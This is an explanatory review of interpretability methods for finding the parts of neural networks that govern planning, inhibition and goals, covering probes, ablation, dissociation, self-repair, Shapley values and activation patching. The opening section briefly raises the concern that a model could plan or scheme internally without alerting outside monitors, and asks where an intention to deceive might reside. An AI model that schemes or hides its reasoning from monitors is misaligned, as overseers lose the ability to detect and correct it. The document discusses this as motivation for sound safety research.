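# Locating control-relevant components inside large neural networks

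## What it means to locate control in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Developers design the training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers on which the behaviour depends. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms. Some of its researchers look for what controls a network, meaning whatever makes it prepare for something several steps ahead, hold back a response it would otherwise give, or pursue one goal when it could pursue another. A part of the network is control-relevant if it governs any of these, but not if it only recognises an object, stores a fact or keeps a sentence grammatical.

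The approach is modeled on neurology. Some people with frontal lobe damage can still speak, see and remember, but have trouble carrying out a plan, suppressing a habit or keeping to a goal. Such cases suggested that control has machinery partly separate from the skills it directs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how early neural network researchers disabled units at random and found graceful degradation, in which performance fell gradually as the damage spread, as it does in brains. Disabling only the units that a researcher suspects of a particular role is closer to the neurologist's method.

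*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the field back to the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to train a network. The networks in that paper were so small that the researchers inspected every weight and activation by hand. Networks soon became too large for this, and in the 2010s researchers relied on correlations between a network's internal states and properties of its input. Around 2017 some began to alter the internal states directly, and in 2020 a method for scoring the causal importance of single units brought that practice into wide use.

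Researchers want to locate control in a neural network so that they can predict, monitor or alter what the system pursues, and Sharkey and colleagues list all three among the aims of the field. Observing behaviour alone may not be enough. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, worry that a language model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors it from outside. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) ask whether a network that deceives holds the intention to deceive in particular parts or throughout. If the intention is in a few parts, people could monitor or edit those parts, but if it is spread over the whole network, they have no obvious place to start.

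### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. Questions about Paris and Berlin run through the same weights but produce different activations. Networks compute in stages, called layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. The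 stream is a shared channel that does no computing itself. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. A head scores every available token, collects information from the streams of the tokens that score highly, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs sum, so a researcher can delete or exchange one head's output without changing the others in that layer. The MLP works within a single position, and each of its neurons computes one number from the stream there. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token, adds a token to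 the text and starts again. If a model prepares a word eight tokens before writing it, that preparation must exist in these activations, because the text does not yet contain it.

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and passes a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. That vector holds everything the network retains about the past. In some game-playing networks, the hidden state has the shape of the board, with many numbers for each square. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, and the network computes it by the same rule at each one.

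Heads, neurons and channels all appear in a network's blueprint. Directions do not. A direction is a weighted mixture of activations,

d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + … + b,

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of individual neurons. The researcher has to find the coefficients α, β and b, often by training a small auxiliary model. A feature is a direction, or a unit of such an auxiliary model, that is active when one interpretable property is present, for example that the text is in French. Features often fail to line up with single neurons, since networks can store more features than they have dimensions (an arrangement called superposition).

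A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out for an experiment, from a whole layer down to one neuron or direction. Researchers must therefore choose which kind of component to examine before they can say where control is located, and Mueller and colleagues describe the trade-offs of each choice. A model has so few layers that even a slow method can test them all, but each layer does many jobs, so interfering with it tends to have side effects. Neurons are finer and still easy to list, but one neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike, and n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, which is too many to search. Attention heads are fewer than neurons, though almost all of them also have several roles. Although directions often match a human concept better than any of these, there are infinitely many, and the training that finds one can introduce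 errors.

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues the same about neurons, parameters and attention heads. Failing to find a goal in one kind of component is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it, since a network with no neuron for a goal may still represent it as a direction in activation space. A successful search can also mislead, because "Layer 30 holds the plan" may be true even if that layer holds many other things.

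### Planning, inhibition and goals

Words such as "plan" and "goal" come from human psychology, and an observer can read them into almost any competent behaviour. He et al. observe that interpretability research has concentrated on physical circuits and paid much less attention to defining the behaviour those circuits are supposed to explain. They ask, for example, what "lying" formally means when the liar is an AI system. Definitions that specify an experiment partly address this problem.

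Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation as latent planning only if it meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a context into which that word or concept fits (backward planning). They give a borderline case in which a model, given "The capital of Texas", writes "is" and then "Austin". The model may represent Austin from the word "Texas" onwards, and removing that representation may prevent the answer. But "is" would be the obvious next word even to someone who didn't know the capital, so the representation probably has no effect on it. Without that effect, the backward condition is not met and the case is one of recall. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar test for single features, in which the feature must promote a later word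 and subtracting it from the residual stream must change the next word.

A component inhibits a response if it makes that response less likely than it would otherwise be. Removing the component should therefore make the response appear or become more frequent, which is the opposite of the usual result of removal. The absence of a response is weak evidence of inhibition on its own, because the network may never have been able to produce that response. The literature also uses "inhibition" for suppression by researchers. In the "inhibition experiments" on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers force chosen features below zero, which does not require any component of the model to be inhibiting a response.

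A component represents a goal if replacing it redirects the network's behaviour without reducing its skill. If altering a component merely breaks the network, the failure doesn't show what the component was for. Lindsey and colleagues provide a small-scale example of the right kind of result. They prompted a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found features that correspond to finding an antonym. They then suppressed these features and inserted features for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages, which shows that the intervention changed the task while leaving the model's command of vocabulary intact. It is doubtful whether such a brief task counts as a goal, but researchers searching for goals would look for the same pattern.

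### Four claims about one rhyme

When a paper reports that a component "does" something, the evidence may support any of four claims, from weakest to strongest: the information is present in the component, the network uses it, the network needs it, or the component is specific to that one function. A rhyming couplet helps illustrate the differences. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" at the line break and write the rest of the line to end with it.

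A researcher can show that the rhyme is already present at the line break by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used about the simplest kind, softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the activation vector h by a learned weight matrix W, adds a learned vector b, and turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets completed by the models and tested them on 200 more. In the largest models of three families, the probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the tokens just after it, even though the rhyme word was eight tokens away on average. In general text, a probe that predicted the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies.

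A successful probe is good evidence that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. The couplet result could have a similar explanation. If attention heads at the line break draw heavily on the last word of the first line, traces of its sound will end up there whether or not any later step uses them. A flexible probe can also memorise the answers in its training data, and any probe can pick up a property that merely accompanies the one of interest. Hanna and Ameisen add the case of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning. A failed probe is not conclusive either, since a linear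 probe can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

According to Millière and Buckner, the main philosophical theories hold that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probes test only whether the pattern carries information.

Use calls for an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts such as a line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the state at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Mueller and colleagues give the general form of such a measurement, the indirect effect:

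IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the component, and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a rhyme with "fear". The formula compares the output when z has its natural value z₁ with the output when the researcher sets z to z₂.

In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the swap at the best layer redirected the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions (five pairs of prompts, with an interval from 48 to 78 per cent). In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it had almost no effect, even though the probes had found the rhyme at the line break there too. Those models kept using the last word of the first line. Evidently, a probe can find information at a position where it has little effect on the output. Even for Gemma, Ma and Rui do not rule out that a state at the line break influences the rhyme only when an experimenter inserts it.

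Ablation addresses that doubt because it tests what the network does when one of its own activations is removed. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The features were therefore necessary for producing "rabbit", but not for rhyming or even planning, since "habit" was already available at the line break as a second candidate.

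Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models need a planned noun to choose the article before it. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The researchers took examples that the models had answered correctly and set the features for the planned noun to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct article only when that article was "an". When it was "a", which is much more common in English, the models did about as well without those features. So whether a model needs a component can depend on the input. Mueller and colleagues also point out that when a researcher removes one attention head, others sometimes compensate, so an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the component was doing nothing.

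Specificity requires that other abilities survive the removal. Damage to almost any heavily used part of a network may spoil a couplet, so a lost rhyme means little unless other abilities are tested too. A test would remove the candidate features and check whether the model can still write a grammatical second line, make sense, and say what a rabbit is. (Neurologists prefer a double dissociation, in which damage to a second component causes the reverse pattern of loss.) Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme. In their controls, they replaced the state at the rhyme word with a string of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the target rhyme rarely, if ever, appeared. These controls show that the content of the inserted state matters, but they don't show what else the state carries.

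The features in these experiments may also not be specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features appear to represent the planned word both in planning contexts and elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues used a "green" feature that can steer a line of verse towards the word "green", but the same feature is active on that word in many kinds of text. Removing it everywhere would presumably impair the model's handling of the word in general as well as the plan. In their couplet, steering these word features changed the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break. Anyone claiming that a component is specific to planning would therefore have to specify a position in the text as well.

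## Ablation experiments and what a lost ability shows

When a researcher disables a component in an ablation experiment, the rest of the network keeps its weights and gets no further training, so it has no opportunity to relearn a lost ability. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A in a model M as

Δ = P(M without A) − P(M),

where P measures error, so a larger Δ means more damage. They count any departure from the intact model's own predictions as error, while other studies use accuracy on a task. Either way, Δ depends heavily on what the researcher puts in A's place, and it is hard to judge without the results of ablating other components.

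### Comparison tasks and random controls

Suppose a probe identifies 20 of a model's 1,000 attention heads as likely to be involved in planning. The researcher replaces the output of those heads while the model does a planning task, then does the same for tasks that need little planning, such as recalling facts or judging grammar. Planning accuracy falls from 80 to 50 per cent, and the other scores hardly change. The researcher then repeats the procedure with many random sets of 20 heads. If planning accuracy stays above 75 per cent with the random sets, the original 20 heads matter more to planning than most heads do. If it also falls to about 50 per cent with the random sets, planning is easy to disrupt and the experiment has not located anything.

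The random sets should come from the same layers as the candidates. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that damage to small language models had almost no effect when it was more than about 70 per cent of the way through the layers. Almost any set of early heads would look important compared with random heads from those later layers.

*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) illustrates the need for controls. The researchers trained networks to steer a robot that guides a metal loop along a wire without touching it. They divided the neurons in the second-to-last layer into ten groups and zeroed one group at a time. Each removal shifted the steering in one direction whatever the input image, and none abolished a movement altogether. The researchers concluded that the network showed clear localisation of function.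 But they had drawn the groups more or less arbitrarily, so the result may only show what happens when any arbitrary group of neurons near a network's output is removed. Each group pushes the output in some direction, so removing the group shifts the output the other way.

### What to put in the component's place

A component has to output something, since later layers expect a vector of a certain length. If A(x) is its activation on input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random, the usual replacements are:

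- zero ablation: A(x) → 0
- mean ablation: A(x) → E[A(X′)], the average over many inputs
- resample ablation: A(x) → A(X′), the activation from one other input
- directional ablation: h → h − (h·r)r, where h is an activation vector and r is a direction of length 1.

Directional ablation removes only the part of h that lies along r. If h = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then h·r = 7, and subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). This changes both neurons, but the result has no component along r, whatever the input. Later layers can add the direction back into the residual stream, so removing it throughout the network requires repeating the subtraction at every layer.

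Setting a component's output to zero to represent its absence may give it a value it never normally takes. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, and a later neuron subtracts 5 from it to measure the deviation from normal. The neuron's result ordinarily stays between −1 and 1. With the head zeroed, the result is −5, and the layers after it receive a number far outside the range that occurred in training. The model may now fail because of that number, even if the head contributed nothing useful. Similarly, according to *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that would not occur naturally.

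Li and Janson separate the two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that no input would produce. Resample ablation can spoof too, because a head output taken from a different poem gives later layers information about the wrong poem. Even a mean can be unnatural. If a component outputs +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, its mean is near 0, which neither produces.

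Their own method, optimal ablation, looks for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))].

Here M_A(X, a) is the model's output on input X with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far that output is from the intact model's. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, finds a* by starting from the mean and improving it. Because a* is the same for every input, it deletes everything the component conveyed about the particular input. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Even a random replacement only averages the damage done by different constants, and that average can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

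Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. Nearly nine-tenths of the importance that zero ablation assigned to a typical component was therefore an artefact of using zero as the replacement. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, which uses the activation from the same sentence with other names in it. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

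Optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, since any value given to a component may carry some information. Mean and optimal ablation can also miss components that represent goals, because both take their constant from a chosen set of prompts. If all the prompts set the same goal, a component that represents it will have nearly the same activation on each prompt. Replacing that activation with its average will preserve the goal and change almost nothing. The prompts must cover several goals for the constant to remove one.

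### Single and double dissociation

When ablating a component impairs one task and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. It shows that the component matters more to the impaired task, at least at that level of damage, but this may be because the impaired task is harder. A model that can barely do long multiplication but judges grammar easily will probably lose the multiplication first, whichever component is ablated.

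A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply more fragile than the other. For example, damage to component A might impair multiplication but spare grammar, while damage to component B does the reverse. The two tasks must then depend on different components to some extent. This doesn't show that A is used only for multiplication, or that the network consists of separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which damage to a network without separate modules produced crossed deficits of this kind.

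Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, are sceptical of both designs. They recount an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not the others, even though they performed simple operations that had nothing to do with any particular game. Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading" because they made these transistors look specific to one game. Fakhar and Hilgetag argue that a double dissociation has the same weakness, because it still relies on damaging one part at a time.

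One alternative is to search over all the attention heads together. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave every attention head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. They froze the model's weights and adjusted only the gates to make the model predict the correct text for a task as well as possible. A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps, or that it makes no difference and fitting left its gate where it started. To distinguish these cases, they fitted the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (which gives G⁺) and once with a slight pressure towards 0 (which gives G⁻).

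| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | no change |

They tested the scores by switching heads off in order of rank in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and performance changed as the table describes. But they compared facilitating heads with an equal number of irrelevant ones, which is an easier test than a comparison with random heads because the method had already selected the irrelevant heads for making no difference. Closing a gate is also a zero ablation, so spoofing may affect the scores. In syntax and commonsense tasks, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating and nearly two-thirds were irrelevant. In mathematics, 52.6 per cent were facilitating, possibly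 because a worked solution requires many skills.

Nam and colleagues then looked for something close to a double dissociation. A model can work out which task to do from examples (hot–cold, tall–short) or from an instruction to give the opposite of a word. They used five simple word tasks to fit gates that would make a Llama model fail when given examples but still succeed when given an instruction. They tested the gates on a sixth task not used in the fitting, then reversed the roles of examples and instructions. In both directions, accuracy collapsed on the targeted format and was mostly preserved on the other. This result is relevant to control because the two formats require the same vocabulary but differ in how the model identifies the task.

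The separation was sometimes only partial. When the task was to turn singular nouns into plurals, the gates that targeted instructions reduced accuracy on instructions from 98 per cent to 0 and accuracy on examples only from 98 to 92. The gates that targeted examples reduced accuracy on examples to 0, but accuracy on instructions also fell, from 98 to 21 per cent. Only two of the six tasks, translating English to French and changing the present tense to the past, showed good separation in both directions. Some of the heads that identify the task probably also help to carry it out.

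### Lesions and aphasia

Roll and colleagues borrowed both their method and their outcome measure from neurology. Aphasias are language impairments that follow brain damage, and clinicians describe them by their symptoms. The researchers lesioned five language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. In every layer they targeted seven weight matrices, one at a time. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The other three, the gate, up and down matrices, belong to the MLP. The researchers set each weight in the targeted matrix to zero with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which is the severity of the lesion. Such a lesion affects everything the model does, unlike ablating an activation on one input.

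The lesioned models produced 112,426 responses to prompts for tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms. Attention and MLP lesions caused similar amounts of harm overall, with at least one symptom in 56.8 and 59.4 per cent of responses respectively. But MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and word forms. These differences remained when the researchers matched the lesions for total symptoms and when they replaced weights with their means instead of zeros.

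This is far from a double dissociation, because both kinds of lesion caused both kinds of symptom. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was only 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when the lesions were complete. The symptoms also concern language more than control, with the possible exceptions of drifting off topic and getting stuck in repetition.

Two earlier studies claimed that lesioned language models reproduce particular types of human aphasia, such as Broca's and Wernicke's. Roll and colleagues scored the models' output and 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia in the same way. They agree that some lesions resemble some diagnoses more than others, but any damaged model will be closer to one diagnosis than to the rest, and the symptoms were very different. Anomia, the inability to find a word, appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human texts and 0.3 per cent of the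 models' responses, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9 per cent and 43.4 per cent respectively. In a smaller sample that speech-language pathologists had annotated, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. The researchers always took the most probable next token, which encourages repetition and makes the comparison of loops somewhat unfair to the models, but this would not explain the near absence of anomia. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasias depend on how the human brain organises language and are not a general result of damage to any language system.

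### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when other components compensate for one that researchers have removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts for it to complete, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer, with everything else held fixed. (A logit is the score a token receives before the model turns scores into probabilities.) The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when the researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

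For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should have been at least as large because an ablation also removes information that later layers would have used. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the same answer. Late MLP layers normally lowered the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Earlier work on GPT-2-small had found similar "backup heads" and suggested that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so favours networks that still work when some units are missing. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause.

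Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, removing it should cost 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

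Part of the repair needs no other head or MLP at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. In their measurements, this rescaling offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. Zero ablation changed the scale the most, and for one head it could raise the correct logit even when the head had been contributing to it.

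Another part of self-repair comes from components that stop opposing an earlier component once it is removed. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Such opposition appears to be common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer often began to write in the direction of the missing contribution instead, though they caution that this effect may have a separate cause. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show opposition between successive layers in ordinary runs,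 so this opposition cannot account for all self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a network may best withstand the loss of its more important components. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches that only sort components into important and unimportant. Networks usually repair only part of the damage from an ablation, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the main ones should still stand out. Borderline components could be misclassified, and the size of an ablation effect is a poor guide to how much a component contributes in the intact network.

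### Removing components together

Two components can mask each other's importance even without any of these mechanisms. Suppose that heads A and B each suffice for a task, so the model's accuracy is 0.9 with either or both heads and 0.1 with neither. Removing either head alone leaves accuracy unchanged, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 0.8.

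The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides that 0.8 between the heads. Start with neither head and add them one at a time. If A comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 0.8 and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and B's is the same. For N components, the general formula is

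φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of components that come before i in a given order, and v is the network's performance when only the components in brackets are working.

The Shapley value corrects the mistaken zeros but does not show how the heads work together. In each arrangement below, accuracy is 0.9 with both heads and 0.1 with neither.

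| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each head adds its own share | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The task needs both heads | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Removing one of the two heads would switch the behaviour off if the task needed both, but would do nothing if either sufficed. Anyone who wanted to switch it off would therefore need to tell these cases apart, which takes the single and joint ablations as well as the Shapley values. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, so researchers can only sample the joint ablations.

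Large language models seem to contain redundancy of this sort. When Roll and colleagues moved to a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When they damaged the gate matrices of several layers at once, at a severity of only 25 per cent, 41 per cent of responses fell into repetition loops. The same damage to the key matrices produced loops in 2 per cent of responses, which is near the baseline rate.

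Nam and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated their search for facilitating heads ten times from different random starting points. In at least one run, 84 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering. But on syntax and commonsense tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of heads in most models were facilitating in every run. Mathematics was more consistent, at 18 to 38 per cent depending on the model. The searches had evidently found different sets of heads that were each sufficient for the task, so a head can be necessary to one set even though the model can perform the task with another. *Lost in translation*, which discusses causation in the brain, calls such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

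Fakhar and Hilgetag carried out joint lesions on a network small enough to study thoroughly. An evolutionary algorithm had built it to play the arcade game Space Invaders, with 12 inputs and six possible actions. It played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. When the researchers silenced one neuron at a time, two input neurons appeared to be essential, and a neuron labelled 0 appeared to do almost nothing. When they then cut one connection at a time, the most harmful cut was to a connection from neuron 0 to itself. Yet silencing neuron 0, which removed that connection and its ten others, had done little harm.

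To resolve this, they estimated Shapley values by removing the elements in 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential neuron in the network, and its connection to itself accounted for much of that influence. The connection was inhibitory, so without it the neuron presumably sent signals that it would otherwise have held back. Losing neuron 0's signals harmed the network less than receiving the wrong ones, much as deletion may harm a language model less than spoofing. They also found a handful of pairs in which damaging one element impaired play and then damaging the other restored it, which neurologists call the Sprague effect when it occurs in brains. Ablating only one element of such a pair would have given a misleading account of both.

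A component may also matter only at certain moments, as the rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku did at the line break of a couplet. A single Shapley value averages over time, so it doesn't show when the component matters. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues have since adapted joint lesions to track how an element's contribution changes over time (*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, 2024).

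## Swapping activations to trace a pathway

Ablation removes everything a component conveys, so ablating an attention head that carries both a prompt's language and its subject removes both. Activation patching, which swaps in the head's activation from another prompt, changes only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals which components process the landmark, while inserting activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals which ones process the language. A third pair of prompts, ending in "the city of" and "the country of", reveals which components determine the fact to look up. That pair is the most relevant to control, because the building stays the same and only the request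 changes.

### One substitution and one measurement

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Write a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in one respect and, ideally, have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both prompts, save the activations and measure the output.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the corrupted run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.
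4. Measure the output again, then repeat the last two steps for the next component.

The measurement is usually a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts every component on the same scale:

normalised effect = (patched − clean) / (corrupted − clean).

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −2 on the Louvre prompt, and patching one MLP layer lowers it from 4 to 1. The effect is (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4) = 0.5, so patching this layer alone moves the logit difference halfway from its Colosseum value to its Louvre value. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it changed the logit difference as much as replacing the whole prompt would. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, because each patch also changes what later components compute.

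A logit difference can make a patch look effective when it has only damaged the model. If the damage left the model with no preference between the two cities, the difference would be 0 and the normalised effect 0.67, even though the patch had carried over no information about the Louvre. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure, since a component that supplies a third of the evidence for an answer may never change which answer ranks first.

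Some studies add random noise to the vectors of the clean prompt's tokens instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corruption or metric could change the conclusion. They recommend replacing words with comparable ones, and they give tentative evidence that some kinds of corruption put a model in states it would not normally enter. But patching between matched prompts traces only what differs between them. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds the components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country.

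### Necessary and sufficient components

Noising means putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs the component's normal activation. Denoising reverses this by putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the original answer. The baseline for denoising is the corrupted run, so the effect becomes (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted).

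The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose that components A and B both feed into the answer:

| Arrangement | Corrupted A in a clean run | Clean A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | answer lost | no effect |
| Either A or B suffices | no effect | answer restored |

Heimersheim and Nanda also imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words as necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. A late component can therefore pass a sufficiency test while doing little of the computation.

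Backup heads create the "either suffices" arrangement in real models. GPT-2-small has backups for the heads that copy the correct name to the end of sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the apple. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured the necessity of each group by noising. The main heads scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74, the reverse of the expected order. The paper then repeated the test while holding various later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, and averaged the results. The main heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This method does not always help. In a search for the components behind five tasks, holding all the later candidates fixed made the results worse in GPT-2 and Llama and improved only one of three measures in Qwen3.

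### Following one route

A patched activation affects every later component that receives it. Path patching limits the change to one of those components, which shows what route the effect takes. To isolate the route from A through B to the output, a researcher computes what B would produce if only B received A's corrupted activation, then inserts that result into a clean run. To isolate the direct route from A to the output, the researcher corrupts A but holds all later components at their clean values.

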